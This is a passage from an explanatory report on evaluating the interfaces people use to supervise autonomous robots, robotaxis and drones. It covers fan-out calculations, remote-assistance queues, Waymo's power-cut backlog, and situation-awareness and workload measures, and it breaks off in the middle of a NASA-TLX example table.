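# Human-Factors Evaluation of Interfaces for Supervising Autonomous Robots and Vehicles

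## What supervising an autonomous machine involves

Human-factors evaluation examines whether people can do a job with the equipment they have. Here the job is supervising robots, drones and driverless vehicles. A supervisor is responsible for monitoring one or more autonomous machines and acting when needed. The equipment is an interface, usually a set of screens, alarms and controls, and the supervisor may be on a different continent from the machine. Evaluators assess whether the interface lets the supervisor notice a problem, understand it and respond effectively in time.

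### One request from start to finish

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked companies about the people who remotely assist their driverless vehicles. Seven companies replied, including the trucking company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The robotaxi company Motional described a case in which a robotaxi enters a pickup area and meets unusual traffic controls. Its automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive the car) stops the car and sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around the blockage. The driving system then checks the surroundings again and moves only if the path is clear.

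Supervising an autonomous machine involves six steps: monitor, notice, diagnose, decide, act, and hand control back. At Motional, the car does most of the monitoring itself. When a person does it, the interface has to show what each machine is doing beside what it should be doing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, recommended displaying target values for this reason. The interface should also show how old its information is, since a frozen video of an empty road looks like a live one.

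Noticing happens when something gets the person's attention. Here the car's request does that, and in other systems an alarm does. Bainbridge wanted alarms to use sound, preferably with some analysis of what they mean, and warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people.

The agent then has to work out why the car stopped, without having followed the trip so far. Camera views, the objects the software has detected and its planned path should appear together at this point. Bainbridge advised against making operators switch between displays for information they need for a single decision. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that its tool shows staff what the driving system detects, including sounds, and what it plans to do.

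To decide, the agent needs to know the options, including leaving the car where it is and sending someone out to it. Bainbridge doubted that a ready-made plan only saves effort, because people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through.

Acting means sending the instruction, and the interface must then show what happened to it. Motional's driving system can decline a suggestion, so the screen has to distinguish "sent" from "carried out". Handing back is simple in this case because the agent never controlled the car's motion, though the agent still needs to see that the trip has resumed. Handing back takes more care when a person has been driving. If the display leaves any doubt about who has control, the person may stop driving when the machine has not taken over.

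### Supervisory control, remote driving and remote assistance

The standard treatment of such arrangements is a book by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who called them supervisory control. A person gives a computer instructions from time to time and receives information back, while the computer runs the moment-to-moment loop of sensing and acting. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes supervisory control alongside three other arrangements. In teleoperation, which is remote driving when the machine is a vehicle, the person controls the motion directly. In shared control, the machine combines the person's commands with its own assessment of the surroundings. In traded control, the two take turns, as when a person gives a robot one destination and leaves it to get there.

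In practice, these arrangements differ in how well the robot performs when its operator neglects it. Crandall and colleagues plotted a robot's expected performance against the time since its operator last attended to it. Performance drops almost immediately under teleoperation, stays constant under full autonomy (at a lower level, given the technology of 2005), and declines more gradually under intermediate schemes. Those curves are used to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at acceptable performance.

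The usual vocabulary for road vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, by the engineering standards body SAE International. In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and the vehicle continues to perform the whole driving task. In remote driving, the person performs part or all of that task in real time, including braking, steering and acceleration, and has the authority to overrule the automated system.

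The same manoeuvre can count as remote driving or remote assistance, depending on whether a person or the vehicle does the driving. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that has to pass an obstruction. If a person steers it past from a distance, that is remote driving and the vehicle counts as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the pass on its own, that is remote assistance and the vehicle counts as Level 4. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026 edition) similarly requires a person to drive at Level 3 after an alert or an evident malfunction, but does not require anyone to drive at Level 4 to keep the risk down.

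The UK standards body, BSI (2023), defines remote driving differently. It includes even monitoring the road from beyond line of sight, if the purpose is immediate, safety-critical intervention. Someone who watches a video feed with a finger on a stop button is therefore a remote driver, even if they never steer. This definition seems more useful for evaluators, because such a person needs an interface fast enough for driving.

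The seven companies described their own arrangements to the senator as follows.

| Company | When remote staff become involved | What they can do about the vehicle's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | A truck sends a request in certain scenarios | Give information and advice only |
| May Mobility | The vehicle proposes a choice outside its pre-approved behaviour | Approve it or suggest another; no access to speed, brakes or steering |
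| Motional | The vehicle makes a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and requests help | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the vehicle to move or stop |
| Nuro | The vehicle meets uncertainty or an unusual situation | Give structured input, which the driving system can override |
| Tesla | The driving system or a rider requests help | Give advice, change the path, nudge the vehicle at low speed; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
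| Waymo | The driving system sends a question, sometimes when it could proceed anyway | Suggest paths; in rare cases prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only on request | Suggest a path |

The Tesla and Waymo rows are near the boundary between remote assistance and remote driving. Tesla allows remote driving after its staff have tried everything else. Tesla says in one part of its letter that staff can take control at 2 mph or less, and in another that the car must be stationary, so an evaluator would need to know which condition the software enforces. Waymo says that it has never used remote driving and that nobody has used its 2 mph tool outside training. But the tool lets a person make a car creep forward at a fixed steering angle, which is close to driving it. All seven letters are the companies' own accounts, written for a legislator.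 Markey also asked how often human input changes a vehicle's driving plan, but no company gave him that proportion.

### Watching and answering

Several of these jobs involve no watching. SAE International separated monitoring from what it called receptivity, giving the example that a person can hear a telephone ring without having been monitoring it. A driver using adaptive cruise control has to monitor both the road and the system without waiting for an alert. Waymo's agents only have to be receptive. They do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, and after each answer they return to a pool to wait for the next request. Most of the time, the driving system resolves the issue itself before an agent replies.

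AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that writes voluntary guidance, uses the word "triggers" for the conditions that prompt a vehicle to request help. An agent who only answers requests depends on these triggers being right, because the agent will not learn of a problem that the vehicle's software fails to detect. Bainbridge raised the same difficulty about alarms when she asked who notices that the alarm system has stopped working. A person who watches continuously could in principle catch such a problem, but research on human attention gives little reason to rely on this.

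### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who stop controlling a process lose touch with it, and they perform badly when they suddenly have to take over again. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and Bainbridge's paper is still the best-known account of how it arises.

She argues that the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, with little thought given to supporting them. The operator's main tasks are to check that the automation is working and take over when it is not.

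Taking over from automation requires skills that decay when operators only monitor. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. A former expert who has spent months monitoring may now perform like a beginner. A takeover also calls for more skill than ordinary running did, because it usually happens when something is already wrong. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. Finally, operators need to understand the current situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone summoned by an alarm has had no such preparation.

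Watching is no easier. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic obstacle is that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions as they occur and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even that takes expertise because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) puts Bainbridge's point, unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for.

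Motional's letter gives a modern example of the leftover tasks. In 2022, about 90% of the company's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These figures are shares, so the total number of interactions may have risen or fallen, but agents now mostly handle other kinds of request.

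Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also suspected that the automation of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Remote assistance may now rely on earlier experience in the same way, since Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote assistants and Tesla looks for candidates with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience. Waymo recertifies its agents every six months and trains them on replays of real events. That should slow the loss of skill, but replays cannot cover faults that have not happened yet. Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies for such cases.

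A 1983 paper about process plants applies only partly to supervising autonomous robots and vehicles. It reports no experiment of its own, and some of the studies it draws on conflict with its argument. Ephrath and Young, for example, found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. The paper's point about manual skill hardly applies to a remote assistant, who never steers, but it applies directly to Tesla's last resort. Its point about building up a picture of the situation applies to every supervisor. Crandall and colleagues include this process in their model as a switching interval, during which the person regains awareness of a robot's state and the robot's performance may keep falling.

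### What a physical machine adds

A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres every second, and it keeps moving while the video travels to the supervisor, the supervisor thinks, and the command travels back. Bainbridge sorted failures by speed for much the same reason. A person can work out what is happening and shut a process down if it can safely be left for several minutes, but a process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

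Other people also move around near the machine. In one recorded case that Waymo cites, a remote agent suggested a route, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter the proposed path. The suggestion may have been sensible when the agent made it. Zoox uses the same safeguard against outdated views of the scene, and wrote that its vehicles would not act on guidance that conflicts with their actual surroundings. This protects bystanders only if the vehicle's sensors detect them.

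The supervisor's view is partial as well. Motional's agents can use the exterior cameras and sensors but have no picture or sound from the cabin. In one of SAE International's examples of remote assistance, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The assistant has to judge from the image alone and can't kick the bag to check, as a person at the roadside could.

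Finally, stopping is not always safe. When a trip cannot continue, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defined as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition allows a stop in the lane of travel, which on a fast road leaves a stationary car in front of moving traffic. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for this situation, to move a stopped car fully onto the shoulder. The problem is worse for drones. Bainbridge gave the example of an aircraft in flight, which nobody can simply switch off, so a person or a system must stabilise it.

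### What an evaluation has to find out

An evaluator of such a system therefore has to establish how many machines one person can handle, whether that person knows what the machines are doing, and how much mental capacity it takes to keep track of them. The evaluator also has to determine whether the person intervenes at the right moment and with the right instruction, whether a stop command takes effect soon enough to matter, and whether the machine can do something its supervisor does not expect, which researchers call automation surprise.

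The answers depend on whether the evaluator tests the display or the person. A simple test of the display is to show people a screen and ask which vehicle needs help. This reveals whether the information is legible, but very little about whether a tired agent would look at it during a night shift. Tests of the person assess whether they are qualified for the work. May Mobility scores trainees against standard rubrics on policy knowledge and performance in simulation before they work with live vehicles, and Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. AVSC (2026) has published voluntary guidance on training, assessment and human factors such as interface design.

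A test of the whole system combines the person, the display, the communication link and the machine, and includes difficult situations, such as two requests at once or a connection that drops halfway through. Such a test is worthwhile because a robot's autonomy and its interface jointly determine how long a person can neglect the robot and how long it takes to put it right. Crandall and colleagues therefore treat the two as one unit, the interaction scheme. A display that worked well with last year's driving software may do worse with this year's, even if the display is unchanged. Scores for the person are similarly limited, since a person can respond correctly and quickly but the car will not move if the driving system rejects the path.

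## How many machines one person can supervise

An evaluator can estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, from two measured times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine performs acceptably without human attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. One person can supervise many robots if each runs for an hour and then needs a minute of attention, but only one robot if it needs constant steering.

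### Fan-out from neglect time and interaction time

Suppose every machine gets help the moment it needs it. Each one then goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and occupies its supervisor for IT of that cycle, which is a share IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. The shares of all the machines cannot add up to more than 1, so the largest possible number is

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The formula comes from research on ground robots. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) applied it to drones in an MIT technical report, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*.

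If a delivery robot runs for 120 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of help, fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. The supervisor helps one robot for 30 seconds, spends the next 120 seconds on the other four, and returns to the first just as it needs help again, with no time to spare. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier findings that interaction should take up no more than 70% of operating time. Three of these robots would take up 60% and four would take up 80%, so the 70% limit reduces the maximum from five robots to three.

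To measure neglect time, an evaluator has someone start the robot, leaves it unattended, and records how long its performance stays above a chosen threshold. The evaluator has to repeat this many times in different conditions, because the same robot may last ten minutes in an empty corridor and twenty seconds in a crowd. A stricter threshold shortens neglect time and therefore lowers fan-out, so a fan-out figure is hard to interpret without its threshold.

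Interaction time is harder to measure because part of it is thinking. It includes choosing a machine, working out its situation, planning what to do and giving the command. Software can log the command exactly, but not the moment when the person started thinking about that machine. In their experiment, Mitchell and colleagues assumed people were attending to whichever drone they had selected. This is reasonable, but it misses any thought people gave to a drone before selecting it.

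### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The simple formula assumes that two machines never need help at once and that the supervisor always knows which one needs it. Mitchell and colleagues dropped both assumptions. A drone may wait in a queue while the supervisor deals with another (WTQ). It may also wait because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs anything (WTSA). The "SA" stands for situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A drone waits during the interaction itself as well, but IT already covers that. In simplified form, their formula is

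FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

If the delivery robot typically waits 10 seconds in the queue and 50 seconds unnoticed, fan-out falls to 120/90 + 1, or about 2.3, so the supervisor can manage two robots instead of five.

The weakness of this version is that waiting times, unlike neglect time, grow as the supervisor takes on more machines. Evaluators therefore cannot use waiting times measured with two robots to predict what happens with ten, and have to measure or simulate them at each team size. The harm done by a second of waiting also varies. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a drone with time to spare before its deadline can wait with little harm until that time runs out, after which any further delay loses the target. They did not calculate fan-out from their own data, and left a comparison of the two formulas to later work.

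### Four drones at four levels of automation

The researchers measured waiting time. Twelve people, nine of them from the US Air Force or an officer training corps, each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Three people worked at each level of automation. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, a quieter one with 7 events that forced a change of plan, such as a new target or a drone that had to return to base, and a busier one with 13.

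| Level | What the supervisor saw | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets and times | The supervisor |
| Passive | The same information on a coloured timeline | The supervisor |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted busy periods and suggestions for relieving them | The supervisor |
| Super active | The timeline, with a notice before each action | The drone, unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

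The super active level is also known as management by exception.

Waits caused by problems the operator hadn't noticed made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Queuing rose from 5% to 11%. Waits from unnoticed problems were less common than the other kinds, but each lasted much longer. People with more of this waiting time also scored much worse (correlation −0.89).

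Both results partly reflect how the researchers measured waiting. They classified a wait as lost awareness whenever it didn't fit the other two categories, so a supervisor who knowingly left a drone alone could count as unaware of it. They also added 30 seconds of waiting for every missed target. Missed targets lowered the score too, so this rule produced part of the correlation. Some misclassification would probably not reverse a lead of 72% to 11%, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

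Management by exception produced the highest scores and the least waiting. People did worst with the active level in the busier session, which the researchers had not expected. Its timeline highlighted problems far ahead, and people responded by trying to rearrange the whole schedule. They kept asking to postpone attack deadlines, even though a request made one minute beforehand had only about a one-in-eight chance of approval. They also neglected the map, and some drones flew through threat areas. More decision support therefore does not always let a person supervise more machines.

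The counts give little support to the claim in the report's summary that management by exception led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. Only eight such errors occurred, one in the quieter session and seven in the busier one. The manual level had the most, and the differences between levels were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). In each case, the target had already come off the list, and a red message and a sound had alerted the supervisor. Supervisors fired anyway at the manual level and failed to stop the drone from firing under management by exception.

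Three people per level are too few to rank the four levels on such rare errors, but a 30-second veto did not prevent all of them. Supervisors at that level correctly cancelled an attack 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these. The other eight times, they deleted the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps.

Overloaded supervisors coped in different ways. One left a drone circling for over seven minutes, so it missed its three remaining targets, but he managed other drones well. Another tried to keep all four going and managed them all badly until he gave up on one. Losing one machine is a very different failure from neglecting all of them, but a fan-out figure does not show which will happen.

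Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the number of vehicles one person can supervise has an upper limit, however autonomous the vehicles become, because the person has to stay aware of events. This is convincing when supervisors have to spot problems themselves, but less so when machines call for help, because any problem the machine's software detects then waits in a queue instead of going unnoticed.

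### Adding robots until performance falls

A more direct way to find the limit is to keep adding machines. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) asked 16 people to supervise teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch 22 objects from a building. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

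The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots lost rose with every increase in team size. Scores were highest with four to six robots. A person with eight robots could have done as well as with six by leaving two idle. Three people held some robots back, but most sent in too many and spent the last minute ordering them out again without objects, often too late.

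So the drop at eight robots happened partly because people divided their attention poorly, which an interface might help with. Crandall and colleagues computed which robot the person should attend to next, but found that dictating this was not enough. They recommended using such predictions as guidance that the person can overrule, because small changes in the situation can make the underlying model wrong.

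Each of these numbers applies only to the task it was measured on. Mitchell and colleagues mention a study in which navy personnel managed up to 12 simulated Tomahawk missiles, which need no help with flying. Other studies found that people could manage two or four drones with basic decision support.

### A remote-assistance centre as a queue

Waymo's remote agents work as a pool, and none has a fixed set of vehicles, so fan-out does not apply directly to them. The pool keeps up as long as requests arrive more slowly than the agents can handle them.

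Waymo told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo said that a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but, like other companies, it keeps its request rates confidential. The following calculation therefore assumes that each request occupies an agent for 20 seconds.

An agent could then answer 180 requests an hour, and 70 agents could answer 12,600, or 4.2 for each of 3,000 vehicles. If each request took a minute instead, the 70 agents could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per vehicle.

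Now suppose requests arrive at 15,000 an hour, 19% above capacity. The backlog grows by 2,400 an hour and reaches 1,200 after 30 minutes. A new request then waits 1,200/12,600 of an hour, or almost 6 minutes. Answering it still takes only 20 seconds, so measuring how fast agents work would not reveal the problem.

Queues at a real centre can be shorter or longer than in this model. Waymo's vehicles resolve most requests themselves, which removes those requests from the queue. But Waymo sends each request only to an agent certified for that type, and reserves the most complex emergencies for a team in the United States. A queue can therefore build up for one type of request while some of the 70 agents are idle.

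Below capacity, sharing vehicles among agents keeps waits short. Suppose each vehicle sends three requests an hour, at random and independently of the others, and handling times vary randomly around 20 seconds. Agents are then busy 71% of the time. If each agent had a fixed set of vehicles, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 50 seconds. If all 70 agents share all the vehicles, the average wait is less than a second, because all 70 are hardly ever busy at once. The same calculation applies to several people sharing a fleet of drones.

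People who share machines have the extra work of coordinating, so that two of them do not deal with the same problem while another is ignored. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, recommended measuring collaboration as well as individual performance, and admitted that their own laboratory had neglected to do so.

### The San Francisco power cut

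On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. According to Waymo's account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests for confirmation spiked. The resulting backlog delayed some replies, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

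Waymo paused its service in the area, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Afterwards, it began giving the driving software information about regional power cuts so that vehicles could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively, and it promised to revise its emergency procedures.

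This is Waymo's own account, and it gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays. Before Waymo published it, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had suggested possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which he labelled as speculation. Wireless links might have failed, or the vehicles might have rejected everything the agents suggested. He also thought companies might have poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo's mention of a backlog fits this last idea but does not show that its system for sorting requests was at fault.

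Smith noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival can then be the wrong policy, because the car that sent the first request may be unable to move until an agent has helped one that sent a later request. Blocked cars may also send requests, so a slow reply can create more work.

### Why an average ratio hides the risk

A ratio such as 43 vehicles per agent is based on an average hour, and it is a safe guide only if vehicles need help independently of one another. At three requests per vehicle per hour, 3,000 vehicles send an average of 150 requests a minute, and the 70 agents can answer 210. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 150, or about 12 requests a minute. Capacity is almost five standard deviations above the average, so requests are extremely unlikely to exceed it in any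 given minute.

The total number of requests varies much more when requests from different vehicles are positively correlated. If the numbers of requests from any two vehicles have a correlation r, the variance of the total is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)r, where N is the number of vehicles. With 3,000 vehicles and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is about 31 times larger and the standard deviation rises from 12 to about 68. Capacity is then less than one standard deviation above the average, even though the average number of requests, the staffing and the ratio have not changed.

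A power cut is a much stronger common cause of requests. If 1,000 vehicles request help at the same moment, on top of the usual 150 requests a minute, the last of them waits almost five minutes. The agents can handle only 60 more requests a minute than usual, so the backlog takes about 17 minutes to clear, and longer if the cars meet more dark traffic signals and ask again. Hiring more agents would shorten these delays, but staffing for such a peak would leave most of them idle on ordinary days.

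With Waymo's fix, cars send fewer requests. But the software now makes decisions that a person used to check, so an evaluator would want evidence that it makes them well at dark junctions. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if needed, will bring in more people, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars out of service helps most before a backlog forms, because a car already waiting in a junction cannot easily leave.

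### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest numbers come from military swarms. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested swarms of ground and aerial robots in mock towns under its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams and colleagues reported on the programme's final field exercise and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size. They estimated the commander's workload with an algorithm that combines five components. *One person can supervise 'swarm' of 100 unmanned autonomous vehicles* (2024), a blog post that reproduces the paper's conclusions, adds that the measurements covered twelve shifts and that commanders in earlier exercises had worked shifts of up to three hours.

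The commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, yet the commander completed the missions. IEEE Spectrum reported that commanders in one demanding multiday experiment were overloaded only 3% of the time. Both findings can be true if the overloads were frequent but short. In a three-hour shift, 3% would be about five and a half minutes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens during those minutes, which an overall average does not show.

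One person can command so many robots because the commander does not deal with them one at a time. Oregon State University, where Adams works, explained that commanders choose a "play" for the swarm and make small adjustments to it, much as a quarterback does in American football. The commander's attention goes to plays, each of which can involve many robots, so fan-out should be calculated from the neglect time and interaction time of plays. Comparing a hundred robots per commander with the four drones of the MIT experiment would be misleading.

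A swarm can also complete its mission while some of its robots are stuck or broken, whereas a robotaxi company has to resolve the problem of every stopped car with a passenger inside. OFFSET is therefore good evidence that one trained person can direct a large group towards a common goal, but much weaker evidence about whether one person could look after a hundred vehicles on separate trips.

The popular science site ZME Science reported that overload often came from having to devise new tactics or reconsider which robots should do what, rather than from the number of robots. If that is right, adding ten robots to a play that is going well adds little to the commander's workload, while a single play that goes wrong can take up all of the commander's attention.

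## Measuring what supervisors know and how hard they are working

Evaluators cannot tell from waiting times alone whether a supervisor missed a problem or chose to leave it for now, so they also measure what supervisors know and how hard they are working. Some instruments have answers that evaluators can check, while others record only what supervisors believe about themselves.

### Three levels of situation awareness

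Most evaluators use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels. At level 1, perception, the supervisor sees that delivery robot 5 has stopped. At level 2, comprehension, the supervisor understands that a van is blocking the kerb ramp and that the robot will not get past without help. At level 3, projection, the supervisor predicts that if the robot stays there for another ten minutes, its battery will not last the trip home.

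Distinguishing the levels is useful because problems at each level need different remedies. If people misread the battery figure, a bigger figure may help. If they read it correctly but don't realize that the robot will run out of charge, the display could show how much charge it will have left at the end of its trip.

Researchers still disagree about whether situation awareness is a single thing. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, describes some critics who regard it as a label for several mental activities and others who consider the three levels too simple because people's expectations also guide where they look. Two instruments with "situation awareness" in their names may therefore measure different things.

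### Freezing the task

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s, tests what a supervisor knows during a simulation. The evaluator first works out what the supervisor needs to know and writes questions about it. The simulation then freezes at moments the supervisor can't predict, and the screens go blank. The supervisor answers from memory, and the evaluator checks the answers against what was actually happening. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, good questions are clear, concern only things relevant to the operator's awareness, and have answers that are plainly right or wrong.

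Here is a possible set for someone supervising six delivery robots, with one supervisor's answers.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Supervisor's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which robots are stationary? | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 |
| 1 | How much charge does robot 4 have, to within 10 points? | 35% | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | Which stationary robot needs your help? | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Why has it stopped? | Blocked kerb ramp | Camera fault | 0 |
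| 3 | Which robot will reach a road crossing next? | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Can robot 4 finish its trip on its present charge? | No | Yes | 0 |

The supervisor scores 3 out of 6, correctly answering both perception questions and one of the two comprehension questions, but neither projection question. The breakdown is more informative than the total because someone else could also score 3 after misreading the display and would need a different remedy.

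One freeze is far too little to judge an interface on, because a guesser gets a yes-or-no question right half the time and a single lapse loses a sixth of the marks. Evaluators therefore need many freezes and several participants.

In the early 2000s, Jean Scholtz and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adapted SAGAT to evaluate supervisory interfaces for robotic vehicles. SAGAT needs new questions for each job, and writing them takes a detailed analysis of the task. A remote assistant who only answers requests doesn't need to know where the rest of the fleet is, so a low score on that question would mean nothing. It would make more sense to freeze the screen 5, 10 or 20 seconds after a request opens and test how much of the scene the assistant has understood.

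Of the 38 instruments that *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers, SAGAT has the most evidence behind it. The main source is a review by Endsley, which examined whether SAGAT detects differences in awareness where researchers expect them, such as between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. These percentages probably overstate somewhat how well SAGAT works, because Endsley invented the technique and journals publish expected differences more readily than failures to find any. They also don't show how large the differences were.

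SAGAT's interruptions might also change how people work. Endsley found 11 studies that tested this, and none showed any harm, though other reviewers consider SAGAT intrusive. A more serious limit is that researchers cannot pause events on a real street, so SAGAT is mostly suited to simulators.

### Timing the reply

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the evaluator questions the supervisor while the task continues and the screens stay on. The supervisor accepts a call when ready, then answers a question such as "Which has less charge, robot 2 or robot 4?" Because the supervisor can look up the answer, the main measure is response time. If the supervisor takes 8 seconds to accept the call and 3 seconds to answer the question, evaluators usually treat the 8 seconds as a sign of workload and the 3 seconds as a sign of awareness.

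The method is based on the idea that awareness can mean knowing where to look. An air traffic controller does not need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if she can find it immediately. She would score lower on SAGAT for not remembering it, although Endsley found no evidence that SAGAT scores depend on working memory.

*Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) compared several measures on 12 air traffic control instructors, who handled simulated traffic in 30-minute scenarios. With SPAM, the instructors took almost 10 seconds to pick up the phone and another 4 to answer the question. Instructors who picked up more slowly had detected more of the errors planted in an earlier scenario, perhaps because they were reluctant to look away from the traffic. A slow pickup may therefore come from concentration as well as from overload, though the sample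 was small.

SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies in Endsley's review. It also harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, which is unsurprising because people have to keep working while they answer. They can also wait until they are less busy to take a question, so the data may miss their busiest moments. SPAM's advantage is that it can be used in a live control room, where a colleague can ask the questions in ordinary conversation.

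### Asking supervisors to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, needs no correct answers. Supervisors rate how much attention the situation demanded (Demand), how much attention they had available (Supply), and how well they understood what was going on (Understanding). The score is

SA = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

In the short version, each rating runs from 1 to 7, so scores can range from −5 to 13.

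Shankar, Jin and colleagues, in *Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness*, used this version in 2004 to compare three interfaces for a robot game of capture the flag. One of them was Julie Adams, who later reported on the OFFSET swarms. Players choose plays, such as "patrol" or "decoy and attack", which the robots then carry out. The original interface listed the play buttons in no particular order. Interface One grouped them into offence, defence and general, and hid the settings that players rarely change. Interface Two also coloured each robot by its fuel level and changed its shape to show what kind of play it was carrying out. Twenty-four volunteers gave these average ratings:

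| Interface | Demand | Supply | Understanding | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.21 | 3.25 | 2.67 | 0.71 |
| Interface One | 3.75 | 5.13 | 5.46 | 6.83 |
| Interface Two | 3.50 | 5.46 | 5.58 | 7.54 |

For the original interface, the formula gives 2.67 − (5.21 − 3.25) = 0.71.

Some of the jump from 0.71 to 6.83 is probably due to practice, because everyone played with the original interface first, as training. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the results. Slightly more than half of the jump came from Demand and Supply, and Interface One mainly made commands easier to find. The colours and shapes, which the designers added specifically to improve awareness, raised the score by only another 0.71, which was not statistically significant. Ease of use evidently affects SART scores. It is unclear whether the players knew any more about their robots, because the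 researchers asked no questions with checkable answers and did not record the game scores.

A more basic weakness of self-ratings is that people can't account for what they have missed. A supervisor who doesn't know that robot 5 has stopped has no reason to give a lower rating. People also tend to rate their awareness higher when things turn out well. Most studies described in *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no significant correlation between SART and scores from questions with checkable answers. SART does correlate with people's confidence, which matters because a confident supervisor who is wrong may not look again.

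### Rating workload

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they performed, how much effort they made, and how frustrated they felt. Each scale typically runs from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, a high number means poor performance, so a higher number means more workload on all six scales.

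The unweighted score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, the supervisor also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale gets picked is its weight. Here is an example for a busy hour with delivery robots:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
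| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
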